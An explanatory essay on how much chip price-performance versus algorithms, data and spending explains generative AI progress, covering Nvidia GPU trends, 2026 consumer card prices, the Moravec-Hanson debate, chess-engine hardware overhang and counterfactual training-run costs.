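# Hardware and Software as Causes of Generative AI Progress: The Timing of Consumer Image Generation and the Measurement of Capability Gains

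## What hardware progress and software progress mean, and how fast chips have improved

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of examples and then produce text, images, sound or video. They have improved through better computer chips and better ways of using those chips, but people disagree about how much each contributed. One view is that new abilities arrive when the chips needed to train and run the models become affordable, and that the invention of particular algorithms has little effect on the date. Image generation on home computers seems to support this view. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture, and anyone with a fairly recent gaming card could run it. Judging whether cheaper chips explain that date, and how much of AI's progress since then they explain, requires separating the effects of several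 things that grew or improved together: the quality of the chips, the money spent on them, the algorithms and the training data.

### What a graphics processor does

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw scenes in video games, which requires repeating much the same calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks also need many similar calculations. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and it produces an answer by multiplying its input by large tables of those weights, layer after layer. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices and vectors, which suits a GPU's parallel circuits better than a computer's central processor. They study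 Nvidia because it dominates the market, with over 80% of sales of desktop GPUs and over 90% in data centres.

Training a model means repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. A developer pays for this once. Running the model, which researchers call inference, computes an answer without changing the weights, and somebody pays for that at every use. Training also needs more memory. With 16-bit weights, a model of one billion parameters takes up 2 GB when it runs. Training it by the usual method takes around 16 GB, because the program also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections. Intermediate results take up further memory. A card that runs a model easily may therefore have far too little memory to train it.

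Extra computation can improve results both when a model is trained and when it is used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large recent gains from letting models use more computing power while they generate an answer. Most attempts to measure progress nonetheless count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

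Four properties of a chip decide what it can do with a model. Arithmetic speed is the one that manufacturers advertise. The unit is FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and a top gaming card of 2025 reaches about 100 trillion of them a second. That is a peak, and real programs fall short of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a range of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training, a share known as utilisation. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.)

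A chip runs at full speed only if the model's weights and working data fit in the card's own memory (VRAM). Otherwise, the program has to fetch pieces from the computer's main memory or disk, which slows it down severely. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between VRAM and the arithmetic circuits. A card that moves 1,000 GB a second can read through a 16 GB model at most about 60 times a second, and faster arithmetic does not raise that limit.

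Number format is how many bits the chip uses for each number, and it affects the other three properties. One billion weights occupy 4 GB at 32 bits, 2 GB at 16 and 0.5 GB at 4. Shorter numbers also take less time to move and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. They are less precise, but the loss is tolerable for much of AI. Developers had to discover this and adapt their training methods.

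### An accounting identity

A single equation keeps the different contributions apart:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

"Dollars spent" is the cost of chip time for a training run. "FLOP per dollar" is hardware price-performance. "Software efficiency" measures how little compute the developer's methods and data need to reach a given result, relative to a fixed baseline.

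Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023, cost about $30,000 that year and has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. If it runs for four years at 40% utilisation, it performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and the rest of the server. At that rate, $10 million buys about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's methods need a quarter of the compute that the baseline methods need, effective compute is four times that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

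The factor of four in that example is a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old training method needs 10²² FLOP to bring a model to a certain error, and a new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹. The gain is the first number divided by the second, or 4. The developer can use less compute for the same result, or use the full 10²² FLOP and get a model that the old method would have needed 4 × 10²² FLOP to match. This assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which is not true of every method. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, and counts better data as well as better algorithms. Filtering bad text out of a training set is therefore software progress, just as a new network design is. Estimates of the overall speed of software progress are very uncertain, but in most of them the required compute falls by a factor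 of several each year.

Buying more chips increases training compute through spending, not through hardware or software progress. A company that doubles its order of the same chip doubles its training compute, but each dollar buys the same amount of compute as before and the company's methods are no better. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from training for longer and 27% from better chips. Longer training also counts as spending because it uses more chip-hours.

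The growth rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) give a similar split. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured 5. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into shares that add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in raw compute and better chips for about one quarter. The rates do not all cover the same period, and both splits rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

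The identity is an accounting relationship and does not establish causes. Companies may have spent more because computation became cheaper, in which case some of the spending term is an indirect effect of better chips. Some improvements are also hard to assign to a single term. A programmer who raises utilisation from 30% to 60% doubles the FLOP delivered per dollar without a better chip. Low-precision arithmetic needs both new circuits and new training methods, so how to divide the credit for it is debatable.

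### Nvidia's chips since 2016

Nvidia releases a new generation, or family, of chips roughly every two years. The first table lists the second-tier and top gaming cards from each generation. Speeds are Nvidia's peak figures for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and prices are official US launch prices, not adjusted for inflation.

| Card | Generation, year | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Launch price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
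|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 | Pascal, 2016 | 8.9 | 8 GB | 320 | $599 | 15 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | Pascal, 2017 | 11.3 | 11 GB | 484 | $699 | 16 |
| RTX 2080 | Turing, 2018 | 10.1 | 8 GB | 448 | $699 | 14 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing, 2018 | 13.4 | 11 GB | 616 | $999 | 13 |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere, 2020 | 29.8 | 10 GB | 760 | $699 | 43 |
| RTX 3090 | Ampere, 2020 | 35.6 | 24 GB | 936 | $1,499 | 24 |
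| RTX 4080 | Ada Lovelace, 2022 | 48.7 | 16 GB | 717 | $1,199 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace, 2022 | 82.6 | 24 GB | 1,008 | $1,599 | 52 |
| RTX 5080 | Blackwell, 2025 | 56.3 | 16 GB | 960 | $999 | 56 |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell, 2025 | 104.8 | 32 GB | 1,792 | $1,999 | 52 |

Most of the gain in speed per dollar came in one step. Speed per dollar was flat between the GTX 1080 and the RTX 2080, tripled with the RTX 3080 in September 2020, and has risen by about a third since. The RTX 3080's peak speed slightly overstates its improvement, because Nvidia got part of the increase by letting a second group of circuits, which had handled only whole numbers, do decimal arithmetic as well, and programs that need both kinds gained less. From the GTX 1080 to the RTX 5080, speed per dollar rose 3.8-fold in under nine years, or about 17% a year. This column doesn't include the speed of tensor cores, the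 circuits for multiplying matrices that every card from Turing onward has and that AI programs use heavily.

Memory per dollar changed little. The GTX 1080 offered 13 MB per dollar of its launch price, and the RTX 5080 offers 16 MB. Every card in the table falls between 11 and 16 MB. Anyone who wanted to run a model too large for their home graphics card in these years had to buy a more expensive card or wait for a smaller model.

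Data-centre chips cost far more and have improved faster. The second table gives their peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and in 16-bit arithmetic, using tensor cores where the chip has them. The prices are estimates because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, Nvidia typically publishes no retail price for such chips and large customers negotiate their own. The P100 and H100 prices are Epoch AI's estimates. The B300 price is derived from Epoch AI's comparison of the closely related GB300 with the P100, and the rest are based on press reports.

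| Chip | Year | 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21 | 16 GB | $5,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 16 GB, later 32 GB | $10,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 40 GB, later 80 GB | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 80 GB | $30,000–34,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 192 GB | $30,000–40,000 |
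| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 75 | 2,250 | 270 GB | $42,000 |

Nvidia has announced a successor generation, Rubin, with 288 GB of memory per chip. Epoch AI's chip price series ends in the last quarter of 2025, so it does not include Rubin.

### Measured rates of improvement

The measured rate of progress depends on which chips are compared, so researchers fit trends to many. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each property. Peak 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and 32-bit speed grew 51% a year, doubling every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth each grew about 23% a year, taking more than three years to double. Launch prices rose 15% a year.

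Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed alone. By the same figures, it grew 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit, while memory per dollar grew only 9% and bandwidth per dollar 8%. Chips can calculate faster than their memory can supply them with numbers, and engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. The per-dollar rates are less certain than the rates for speed alone because about a third of the chips had no reliable price and were left out.

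Several Epoch AI analyses have found that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. In a study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of them ordinary graphics cards, Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 1.33-fold a year. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better cards over time. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) found the same rate for leading data-centre chips, using one-eighth of the inflation-adjusted price of an eight-GPU server as the price of each chip. The server's price matters because these chips cannot run without one.

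Performance per dollar has risen faster in more recent purchases. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the money that buyers spent on them, and found growth of 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This measure gives most weight to the chips that companies bought in quantity. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. A three-year window that ends just after a new generation arrives tends to give a high rate. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) still puts the longer-term trend at a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or roughly 1.3-fold a year, and places Blackwell on that trend.

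Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI includes many chips that AI developers seldom use, and that it measures tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits. Because the two share space on a chip, a manufacturer can add more of one only by giving up some of the other, and Del Sozzo and colleagues prefer to use the speed of whichever is faster. Their objection is sound for describing what buyers got, but less helpful for forecasting. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so they use 32-bit speeds for those years. As a result, the gains from introducing 16-bit arithmetic and then tensor cores appear in their curve as if they were steady growth.

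Chip performance per dollar plausibly improves about 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. At 1.3-fold, a tenfold improvement takes nearly nine years, and at 1.49-fold it takes just under six. A new method that cuts the compute for a task tenfold therefore provides the same gain as six to nine years of chip improvement.

All these rates describe peak speed and purchase price. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), such figures leave out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. Peak arithmetic speed can also understate how useful a new chip is. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Larger and faster memory could produce this gap, as could better software for serving models.

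### Faster circuits and shorter numbers

Peak speed has risen because chips have faster and more numerous circuits, include circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, and use numbers with fewer bits. The data-centre table can be used to roughly separate these effects. From the P100 to the B300, ordinary 32-bit speed rose about 7-fold in nine years, or 24% a year, while 16-bit speed rose more than 100-fold. Epoch AI, describing a larger database of chips, similarly puts growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year and attributes the rest of the gain in peak speed to tensor cores and shorter number formats.

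The 7-fold figure understates what engineers achieved with circuits, since they used much of the new space for tensor cores. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in newer formats with its ordinary 32-bit speed. Tensor cores working in TF32, a 19-bit format that stands in for 32-bit numbers, were about 5 times as fast on average. The advantage was about 8 times at 16 bits and about 13 times at 8 bits. Most of the gain therefore came with the move to tensor cores, and each later halving of the bits multiplied the speed by about 1.6. This split is approximate because the averages cover different sets of chips. The advantage can be larger on individual chips. The H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, and about 30 times as fast at 8.

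Popular figures for chip progress often combine these changes. Epoch AI reports that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did. The specifications in the table give a ratio of about eight when both chips work at 16 bits, so the higher figure is apparently based on the H100's 8-bit speed. Seventeen is the right figure for a buyer whose program works at 8 bits, but it overstates the improvement in circuits by a factor of about two.

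"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes much faster progress. In a 2024 version, Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues traced the claim to a comparison of the P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when at least half of the numbers in a set pattern are zero. Removing a factor of 4 for the shorter numbers and 2 for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130-fold. Most of that comes from tensor cores and from a much larger chip, since the B200 joins two pieces of silicon and the P100 has only one.

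One way around this problem is to multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a chip gains nothing by doing twice as many operations at half the length. Epoch AI used this correction to arrive at its figure of 49% a year. It found that the GB300, which pairs Blackwell Ultra GPUs with a central processor, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price after inflation, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300 works about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, where the usual ratio is 2, so even after this correction, a 4-bit peak overstates the chip's performance for programs that need 8 or 16 bits.

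Using fewer bits per number cannot keep adding to the trend. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Manufacturers can likewise introduce matrix circuits only once, though they can keep enlarging them.

### Consumer card prices in 2026

Buyers sometimes have to pay more than a card's launch price. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners and gamers competed for too few cards, an RTX 3090 commonly sold for far more than its $1,499 launch price. In *Why Are The Most Powerful Graphics Cards So Expensive?* (2026), Fadilpasic blames nearly a decade of such disruption for the cost of flagship cards. The AI industry is a major cause of the severe disruption in 2026.

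TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracks the price of the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. Those prices rose 35% in the three months to the start of November. In the United States, even the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 within a month, 68% above its launch price. That was an outlier, but the average across the ten countries was still 41% above launch.

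The top card, the RTX 5090, was the worst affected. It launched at $1,999, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* records a median price of $4,299 in June 2026 and a lowest price of $5,199 at the start of September. By mid-September the large American online shops had almost none of their own stock left, and third-party sellers were asking $6,500 to $9,500. In Germany the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the official price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). In early November, Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, relayed supply-chain reports of further increases of up to about $500 on versions of the RTX 5090 and around $400 on the RTX 5080.

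More expensive parts are one reason for the price rise. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) cites higher charges from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory modules at $20 each. An RTX 5090 has sixteen such modules, so its memory would cost about $320, a small part of a rise of more than $3,000. Scarcity must explain most of the rest, which fits Leong's account of demand far exceeding supply. The companies that make memory for graphics cards, phones and game consoles also make it for AI chips, and Epoch AI reports that AI demand had already raised prices across those other industries in 2025.

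These prices undo much of the progress in the first table. At $5,199, an RTX 5090 gives about 20 billion FLOP per second per dollar, down from 52 billion at launch. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly what the RTX 3090 gave at its 2020 launch price (24 billion before the adjustment). At $6,500, the figure falls to 16 billion, the same as the GTX 1080 Ti in 2017 before adjusting for inflation. Data-centre buyers saw no such reversal up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and newer chips offered more performance per dollar.

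## The argument that hardware sets the pace of AI

People argued that computing power sets the pace of AI long before anyone generated pictures on a graphics card. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Researchers think of the ideas behind a new ability long before anyone can use them.
2. Nobody can show that such an idea works until the computing power it needs is cheap enough for the people who want to try it.
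3. A new ability therefore arrives soon after the chips for it become affordable, and inventing a particular algorithm a few years earlier or later would have changed the date very little.

The history of language models offers some support for the claim about early ideas. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 article from the research group MIT FutureTech, gives several examples. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957, and by 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. Several researchers independently found early versions of backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in such a network, before it came into general use in the mid-1980s.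 Even so, Jeffrey Elman did not propose using a neural network to predict text until 1990.

Such examples are easier to identify in hindsight. A researcher in 1962 had many plausible ideas, most of which led nowhere, and could not tell which ones only needed a faster computer.

### Moravec's machines and Hanson's question

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early and influential version of the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He claimed that AI programs tend to improve at the pace that researchers get faster machines. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A vision program needed about 1 MIPS to track a white line and about 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS.

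Moravec estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers worked on machines that ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, and the field made little progress. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes the long stall to falling budgets. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and this drop in spending cancelled out the improvement in chips. His measure of computing power is therefore the product of two terms in the accounting identity, dollars spent and FLOP per dollar. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily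 through the same decades.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. If it is the median researcher's, he pointed out, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If it is the best computer that any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990, and some laboratories did have supercomputers.

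Moravec answered that taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would raise each remaining site's computing power 100-fold, equal to about seven years of progress in chips. He also thought the supercomputers in AI laboratories had been of little use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

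Moravec then sketched a model in which computing power per dollar doubles every year, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. If 1,000 researchers each use an ordinary workstation, their machines are fast enough in year 20. Giving the whole hardware budget to ten researchers brings that forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because discovery depends partly on luck, and therefore on having enough people trying. He considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI" in the circumstances of 1998, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it.

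Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines make discoveries. He added that if a larger workforce had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait for cheap hardware and then hire millions of people when it arrived. Few people would expect that plan to work, which suggests that years of human effort also affect the date.

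Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. The RTX 5090 graphics card passed that figure in 2025, although its speed is measured in floating-point operations, which are not quite equivalent to instructions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, Gwern judged that Moravec's dates for AI itself were "holding up" too. The accuracy of these forecasts is good evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence that algorithms don't, because the dates could also be right if software improved alongside the chips.

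### How chips favour some methods over others

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of the task, ultimately because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

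However, search and learning are algorithms, and somebody has to invent versions that keep improving as computation grows. Go programs needed faster machines, but they also needed a way to learn to judge positions by playing against themselves. Sutton's lesson is mainly about which kinds of algorithm work best in the long run, so someone who accepts it can still believe that a particular invention made an ability possible years earlier.

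*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Neural networks made little headway for decades because ordinary processors handled them badly, and succeeded when researchers turned to GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores.

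Researchers needed suitable chips as well as cheaper computation. Companies developed GPUs for video games, not neural networks, so AI progress might have come earlier or later if video games had developed differently. Hooker also warned that specialised AI chips make it more costly to pursue unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to text generation, where current chips favour the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, and may hold back diffusion models that write text.

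Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, disagreed that the winning methods are arbitrary. He argued that brains and neural networks use the same basic principles of learning, and that successful methods adapt those principles to the available hardware, though he admitted to stating this view more strongly than he believes it. On GPUs, successful methods are built on large matrix multiplications. If he is right, researchers who missed one successful method would probably have found another with similar abilities, so the exact date of each invention matters less. Hooker's argument implies instead that a good idea can wait decades for a suitable machine.

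### Chess programs on old and new computers

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. For chess the figure was 88%. Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 gained 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while the computing power they used grew 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 extra points, so growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

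But software also improved throughout those six decades. When two causes rise together, a statistical fit can fail to separate their effects, so the 88% probably includes gains from algorithms that improved as computers got faster.

Running a new program on an old computer avoids part of this problem. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could search. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second), and a home computer with Intel's 486 processor reached 70 MIPS in 1994. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, so an ordinary desktop computer with modern software could have beaten him first. Hippke estimated that the software lagged behind the hardware by slightly more than ten years at most.

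A ten-year lag is hard to reconcile with the claim that abilities arrive soon after affordable chips. One reply is that programmers developed Stockfish using fast modern computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, noted that some of the knowledge in chess programs comes from playing or analysing huge numbers of games, which would have been too expensive earlier. He proposed running the new program on the old computer and the old program on the new one, to separate software improvements that help on any machine from those that help only on big machines. Discussing that proposal, Hippke guessed that 70% of the gain over 25 years came from algorithms and 30% from computing power, almost the reverse of the split that Thompson and colleagues found.

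### The price of one training run in 1946, 2012 and 2026

MIT FutureTech tested the argument on a larger scale by asking what a modern language model would have cost to train on earlier machines. The calculation assumes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and sets aside the need for algorithms and data. The first machine is ENIAC, the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer, which the US Army acquired in 1946. The second is Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success set off the modern boom in neural networks.

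ENIAC cost $487,000 to build and ran for nine years. At 150 kW and 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $237,000, bringing the total to $724,000, or about $12 million in 2026 money. At 500 FLOP per second, the machine could do about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in its lifetime, or roughly 12,000 FLOP per 2026 dollar. The table compares this figure with those for Titan and rented H100s, calculated the same way.

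| Machine | Cost assumptions | Speed in use (FLOP/s) | FLOP per 2026 dollar | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $487,000 to build, 150 kW, 9 years | 500 | 1.2 × 10⁴ | $9 × 10²¹ |
| Titan, 2012 | $97 million to build and upgrade, 8,200 kW, 7 years | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ (25% of peak) | 8 × 10¹⁵ | $12 billion |
| H100, 2026 | $1.50 an hour to rent | 3.96 × 10¹⁴ (40% of peak) | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | $105 million |

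The ENIAC figure is about 70 million times the world's annual economic output today. Titan would have needed about 470 years for the run, so 67 Titans working together could have finished it in about seven years.

From ENIAC to Titan, the cost of computation fell about 720 billion-fold. MIT FutureTech gives 719 trillion, which is too large by a factor of 1,000. From Titan to the H100, the cost fell 114-fold. The first drop is much larger mainly because it covers 66 years rather than 14. The cost fell 1.51-fold per year in the first period and 1.40-fold per year in the second, so hardware progress slowed only a little.

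The figure of 114 is rough. Engineers built Titan for scientific simulations, and its rated speed is for 64-bit numbers, whereas the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. Much of the gain therefore comes from shorter numbers and tensor cores. The 25% utilisation for Titan is a guess that MIT FutureTech checked with two AI models. The size of the run is uncertain too. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A smaller run would lower all three costs in proportion and leave the ratios unchanged.

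MIT FutureTech also compares these gains with growth in investment, using rates of 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. In the article, hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012, but correcting the slip reduces this to only about 1.7 times.

The investment rates also look like growth rates for training compute, which already includes the effect of better chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites a similar rate, 4.1-fold a year, for the training compute of notable models. If spending had grown 4.3-fold a year, a run costing $105 million today would correspond to one costing 14 cents in 2012, but the electricity alone for AlexNet's two graphics cards, which ran for five or six days, would have cost several dollars.

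If the rates describe training compute, they support MIT FutureTech's conclusion better than the published comparison does. Compute grew about 420 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012, less than hardware improved, so better hardware can account for all of that growth. Nobody trained a neural network in 1946, so the start of the trend is an extrapolation. Since 2012, compute has grown about 740 million-fold and hardware efficiency 114-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 million for spending. That is roughly three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, the same share as in Epoch AI's figures since 2020.

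### A giant training run on 2012 gaming cards

In 2012, AlexNet's developers trained it on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. Epoch AI simulated how large a training run such cards could have supported with an unlimited budget, accounting for the time cards spend sending data to one another. The largest run that could finish within three months without losing more than a fifth of the achievable speed to this communication was about 10²⁶ FLOP.

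The simulated run would have needed some 16 million cards. It splits the work in three ways at once: 1,024 groups of cards process different examples, each group divides the model's layers into 32 stages, and 512 cards share the calculations within each stage. At $300 a card, the GPUs would have cost around $5 billion, roughly as much as building the Large Hadron Collider. That excludes servers, cables and buildings. Each card drew up to 244 watts, so the cluster would have needed nearly 4 gigawatts of power.

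Epoch AI describes this run as on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but GPT-4 probably needed less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's cluster had around 20,000 A100s, worth about $400 million. At 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. A run of that size would have taken about 3 million GTX 580s, costing $1 billion.

Using the gaming cards instead of Titan also makes 2012 hardware look better. A buyer who kept the 16 million cards for four years could do sixteen such runs. Each run would cost about $300 million for cards and $500 million for electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. H100s bought for $30,000 each and used for four years would do the same run for about $60 million. On this comparison, hardware improved only about 13-fold before adjusting for inflation, and most of the saving is in electricity.

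No budget could have paid for a training run of this size in 1946, so chip efficiency explains why nobody trained such a model in 1950. By 2012 a rich government or one of the largest companies could have paid for one, so spending explains much of why nobody did. Knowledge explains some of the rest, because both calculations assume today's algorithms and training data, and in 2012 nobody had good evidence that a $5 billion training run would produce anything useful. Money was less of an obstacle for image generators, which took far smaller training runs.

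This suggests an answer to Hanson's question about whose machine sets the pace. At each stage, progress depended on how much computing power believers in large neural networks could afford, and their successes persuaded others to pay for more. In 2012 the believers were mostly academics with small budgets. In a passage that swyx quotes, Gwern estimates that AlexNet's computer cost perhaps $1,500. By 2020 OpenAI was prepared to spend around $5 million on training GPT-3, which Gwern still considered cheap by the standards of government and industry.

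### Cheap computation as a condition for discovery

MIT FutureTech argues that even if algorithms and data were also missing in 2012, both are "downstream of compute". With more computing power, researchers would have seen sooner which ideas were promising, and their results would have attracted more people and money. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small. The huge text collections used to train today's models also depend on hardware, because they exist only thanks to the internet and the millions of people who could afford computers to write on it.

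Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some evidence on how much computation it takes to develop a new idea. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. Nine needed almost no computation, typically because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same calculation and needed only a short test.

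A modest laboratory could have afforded the original Transformer experiments in 2012 if it had known which ones to run. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight P100s, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixty GTX 580s at half their peak speed could have done that in about ten days, and would have cost $18,000 at Epoch AI's price, though their small memory would have made the work slower and more awkward.

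Working out which experiments to run may take more computing power than running them. Barnett could count only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts and the earlier work behind each paper. Many researchers also tested their ideas only on small models, and others had to run much larger experiments to confirm that the ideas worked on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues find that some of the most important algorithms bring most of their benefit at large scale, so a researcher with a small computer might have tried one and rejected it.

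In Barnett's data, the computation behind new ideas has been growing 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in chips. Researchers have evidently been spending more on experiments as well as getting more computation for each dollar. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because researchers with less of it would use it more carefully.

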